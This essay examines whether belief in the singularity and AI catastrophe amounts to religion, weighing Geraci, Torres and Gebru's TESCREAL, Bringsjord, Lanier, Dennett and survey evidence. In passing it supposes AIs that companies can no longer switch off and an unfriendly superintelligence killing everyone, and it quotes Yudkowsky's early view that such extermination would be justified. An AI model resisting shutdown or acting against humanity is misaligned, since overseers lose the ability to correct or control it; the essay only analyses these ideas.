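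Critics who compare belief in the singularity to religion often merge three accusations, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that the belief resembles a religion. The second is that people hold it for religious reasons, such as a need for hope in the face of death. The third is that it serves its promoters' interests or distracts people from harm AI is already doing.

### Doubts inside the circle

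People who took the singularity seriously were among the first to compare belief in it to religion. In his comment for the 1998 exchange, Broderick regretted that the expected dates fell so close to those of "the superstitious", who were then awaiting the year 2000. He asked whether the idea was a mistaken reliance on "some God-in-the-Machine". He also quoted Sandberg's complaint that people ended discussions by saying that nobody could predict anything after the singularity, just as Christians end them with "It is the Will of God". Max More saw the essence of Christian apocalyptic hopes in the idea, and thought its powerful attraction was a good reason to examine it critically.

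Brin placed the singularity in a long tradition that he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of existence through knowledge and skill. His examples included Marxism, eugenics, the nuclear enthusiasts of the 1950s who promised energy too cheap to meter, and the space colony enthusiasts of the 1970s. He said he believed in a coming singularity anyway, because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation. This is a reason to hope for a singularity but no evidence that one will happen.

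Yudkowsky himself used religious vocabulary. In his comment, he called the final stage of the singularity "the Techno-Rapture", after the belief of many evangelical Christians that Jesus will lift the faithful into heaven. He also warned readers that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity".

### How close is the resemblance?

The most detailed comparison is by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008) identifies three main features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies so that they can live there. Geraci found the same features in popular books about AI, especially those of Moravec and Kurzweil.

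Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, gives many examples of resemblances to religion. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst part of a person's death. He and Kurzweil expected people to escape death by uploading their minds to machines, and thought that later minds might bring back the dead by simulating them. Kurzweil described his work as a spiritual quest and wrote that people needed a new religion. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that in Christian prophecy Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces it with a new world. Moravec expected a similar order of events, in which robots would give people a comfortable life on Earth before machines replaced biological life.

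Geraci had less evidence that these ideas influenced engineers. He advertised a survey on robotics websites, and 30% of the enthusiasts who answered had read at least one of the books. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer, however. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Geraci accepted that most robotics research does not depend on them.

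Geraci compared the West with Japan to show that religion shapes how people imagine robots. Shinto priests in Japan performed rituals when some factories installed their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci found that people in Japan welcomed robots into ordinary life and did not need a story about escaping the body. The contrast fits his theory, but Japan and the United States also differ in popular fiction and labour markets, and two countries are too few to separate these causes.

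Whether the belief counts as a religion also depends on the definition of religion. Geraci borrows a broad one, in which religion is the way people work out what it means to be human by comparing themselves with what is above and below them. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, but a campaign for animal rights might too. A definition that requires worship or a supernatural being would exclude most transhumanists. Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, found that some transhumanist stories describe a sudden break in history, while others continue an older liberal faith in steady progress, which has less in common with the Book of Revelation.

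Similarities between belief in the singularity and religion mean little if beliefs that nobody would call religious share them. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares evangelical Christians, AI researchers and climate scientists. Climate scientists also asked people to change how they live and warned of a disaster before most people took it seriously, but this does not make their measurements less reliable. To support the claim that belief in the singularity is religious, a scholar has to find features that writing about AI shares with religious prophecy but not with other warnings. The prediction of a disaster is not such a feature, but uploading and the return of the dead are good candidates.

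Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest another resemblance to religion when they call AI a "millenarian project" because its ultimate goal, a machine as intelligent as a human, always seems to be in the future. This fits the record of missed dates. But AI became far more capable in the meantime, whereas a prophet whose date passes usually can't point to any similar progress.

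Even a close resemblance can have more than one explanation. These writers may have inherited their ideas from Christianity, as Geraci argues. Or their ideas and Christianity may both come from wishes that nearly everyone has, such as the wish not to die, which doesn't depend on a religious upbringing. Hughes (2012), who ran an institute sympathetic to transhumanism, starts from the second explanation, writing that our ancestors imagined radically better lives as soon as they could think abstractly.

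### Do people believe it for religious reasons?

The philosopher Émile Torres left evangelical Christianity and then became a transhumanist. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres says transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". Torres has since left the movement. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that twentieth-century atheists invented transhumanism to replace the meaning and hope they had lost.

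That may be a true account of Torres and some others, but one person's experience cannot show that it is true of a whole movement. A researcher could compare believers in the singularity with programmers of the same age and background who do not believe in it. If the believers were no more likely to have lost a religious faith or to fear death, Torres's explanation would lose much of its support. Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea indirectly by checking whether people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them, and did not find that pattern.

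In *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), the anthropologist Beth Singler drew on fieldwork, both online and in person, among transhumanists and people concerned with superintelligence. She found anxiety behind the hopeful predictions as well as the fearful ones, since people who long for a better world are usually worried about this one. Fieldwork is good evidence of what believers feel, but it cannot show whether the anxiety produced the belief, because someone persuaded by an argument that AI might kill everyone would also be anxious.

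In *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors argued that people who believe in the singularity are fideists, meaning that they believe on faith, without relying on reasons. They compared the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, because both are important events, distant in time, that nobody can now observe. They argued that a rational person could believe in such an event because of a sound argument or strong evidence, and they found neither for the singularity. They did not claim that it would never happen.

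Calling belief in the singularity religious goes too far. Chalmers had set out his reasons premise by premise, and accepting a weak argument is a mistake rather than an act of faith. The accusation is also much stronger against someone who is certain of an intelligence explosion than against someone who gives it a 20% chance. But Bringsjord and his co-authors were right that many believers in 2012 were far more confident than their evidence justified.

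A better sign of faith is that nothing could change the believer's mind. This can be true even of people who collect evidence. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, a group of mostly wealthy women who believed that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford, in southern England. The society sent squares of linen to thousands of people, who soaked them in water and drank the water as a cure. It asked them to report the results and kept an enormous archive of their letters. Its last member, who died in 2012, was still waiting for Jesus to return.

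Yudkowsky's record is mixed by this standard. In 1998 he came close to saying that nothing could count against the singularity. He wrote that if it exterminated people, the reasons would be so good that those people would agree with them if they were intelligent enough. A few years later he gave up this view because he found a mistake in his reasoning about goals, and he stopped trying to build AI quickly. But he kept his belief that the first superintelligence would decide humanity's future, which has had fewer chances to be proven wrong.

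### Whose interests does it serve?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who pioneered virtual reality, wrote that books about the singularity are as common in computer science departments "as Rapture images are in an evangelical bookstore" (quoted in Geraci). His main objection concerns money and power. *The Myth of AI* (2014) gives the example of translation programs, which draw on vast numbers of translations by real people. Companies present the result as the work of a machine, and the translators receive nothing. Lanier compared this to religions whose followers thought they were serving a god when they were really supporting its priests.

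Lanier's account of the translators is easy to check and largely correct, and today's language models depend on far more unpaid human work. But companies would prefer not to pay for data, whatever they believed about the future. To show that belief in the singularity contributes to the problem, Lanier would need evidence that customers, courts or politicians would have demanded that companies pay if they had not thought of AI as a new kind of mind.

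The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the singularity was a distraction. In a 2015 essay, he said it had the marks of an urban legend because it was plausible enough to repeat and had a thrilling ending. He was more worried that people would hand over decisions to machines that did not understand what they were doing, and lose the skills to take those decisions back. He thought this could happen without any further breakthrough.

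The danger Dennett warned of is real, but it is close to the slow catastrophe in which companies come to depend on AIs they can no longer switch off. The main difference is that he expected the machines to be incompetent, while writers on unfriendly AI expected them to be very competent. Since then, AI agents have become more capable and companies have given them more authority, so both worries now apply to the same systems.

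Other critics think that warnings of doom help the companies they are supposed to restrain. The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, argues that people who predict superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. Both groups make AI sound enormously powerful, which helps anyone selling it.

There is some evidence that the warnings had this effect. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in general AI and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and DeepMind's founders met their first major investor through the Singularity Summit. But this doesn't show that the warnings were meant to promote AI, and Yudkowsky now wants governments to ban the products that these companies are trying to build.

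People who call warnings about AI religious can have a financial interest in the debate too. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco, and Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, blamed "Proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". Calling a warning religious is a convenient way to avoid answering it, especially for someone who would lose money if it were true.

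### Seven movements in one acronym

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru made the broadest version of the accusation in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want people to merge with technology and spread through space. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists make the far future a moral priority.

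*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says the paper mainly claims that the ideals behind the race to build general AI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. According to the summary, that movement's prejudices remain widespread among the people building general AI, their systems harm marginalised groups, and talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, adds that nobody can properly test a system for safety when its purpose is undefined.

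Gebru and Torres support this by tracing people and ideas from one movement to the next. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The Extropians' mailing list brought together people who later shaped rationalism and longtermism. These links are good evidence that a small circle influenced the AI companies, but weaker evidence about why engineers build AI today, because people can adopt a goal without the original reasons for it. A stronger test would be whether companies whose leaders hold these beliefs produce more discriminatory systems than other companies.

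The acronym also covers people who strongly disagree with one another. Truthdig counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements as a "TESCREAList", which allows 120 combinations. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the theory "highly polemical" and said it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that the term is "relatively new" and that people are using it with "growing frequency", and regards the disagreements as a family dispute between people who "share most everything else".

 

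The distraction objection is strongest against longtermism. If the future could contain 10^52 people, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would save a trillion lives in expectation, over a hundred times the present population. Almost no present suffering could outweigh that. But someone can worry about unfriendly AI without relying on this arithmetic, because the eight billion people alive now would be among its victims.

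In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms, in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Those who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms throughout. The experiments did not measure how regulators spend their time or donors their money, so the two causes could still compete for both.

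### Kurzweil's hope and the argument for catastrophe

| Part of the comparison | Kurzweil's singularity | The argument for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The old order soon ends | Yes, around 2045 | Yes, if anyone builds a superintelligence |
| A greater power saves or damns | People merge with it and share its abilities | It kills everyone, without judging anyone |
| A small group knows | Partly, though Kurzweil publishes his charts for all to check | Yes at first, but the warning is now widespread |
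| Survivors live forever | Yes, and the dead may return | There are no survivors |

The comparison fits Kurzweil well. He has said that he hopes to recreate his dead father from letters, photographs and other records, so his motives seem at least partly religious in the broad sense. Even so, anyone can check his figures for the price of computing. His claim that a sufficiently accurate copy of a person is that person is closest to faith, because those figures can't show that a simulation of his father would be his father.

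In the argument for catastrophe, nobody is saved by default. In Christian prophecy the faithful have a different fate from everyone else, but an unfriendly AI would also kill the people who had warned about it. The disaster is also conditional, since it comes only if somebody builds the machine, but this is a weaker difference because religious prophecies can be conditional too. In the Book of Jonah, for example, God spares Nineveh because its people repent.

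The early Singularity Institute resembled a religion more than the argument alone does, because it offered hope of paradise as well as warnings of doom. It held that a Friendly AI might end death, and that the work of a few people would decide which future arrived. Muehlhauser wrote that the world had to be saved by "mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers". But none of the argument's five premises is about paradise, and someone who doesn't want to live forever can accept them all.

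Yudkowsky gave the name "Apocalyptism" to the vague idea that critics attack, and summed up their attitude as "It's geek religion, man." He complained that they had dismissed the singularity without learning any of the three theses about it. That is a fair reply to mockery, but not to Geraci, who had read the books closely and did not claim to have refuted them.

The origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for God's plan in the movements of the planets and found laws that astronomers still use. Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word for a conclusion. Anyone can check Kepler's laws against observations, but estimates of the probability that an AI's goals will be unfriendly still depend heavily on judgement, which a longing for paradise or a fear of doom could distort.
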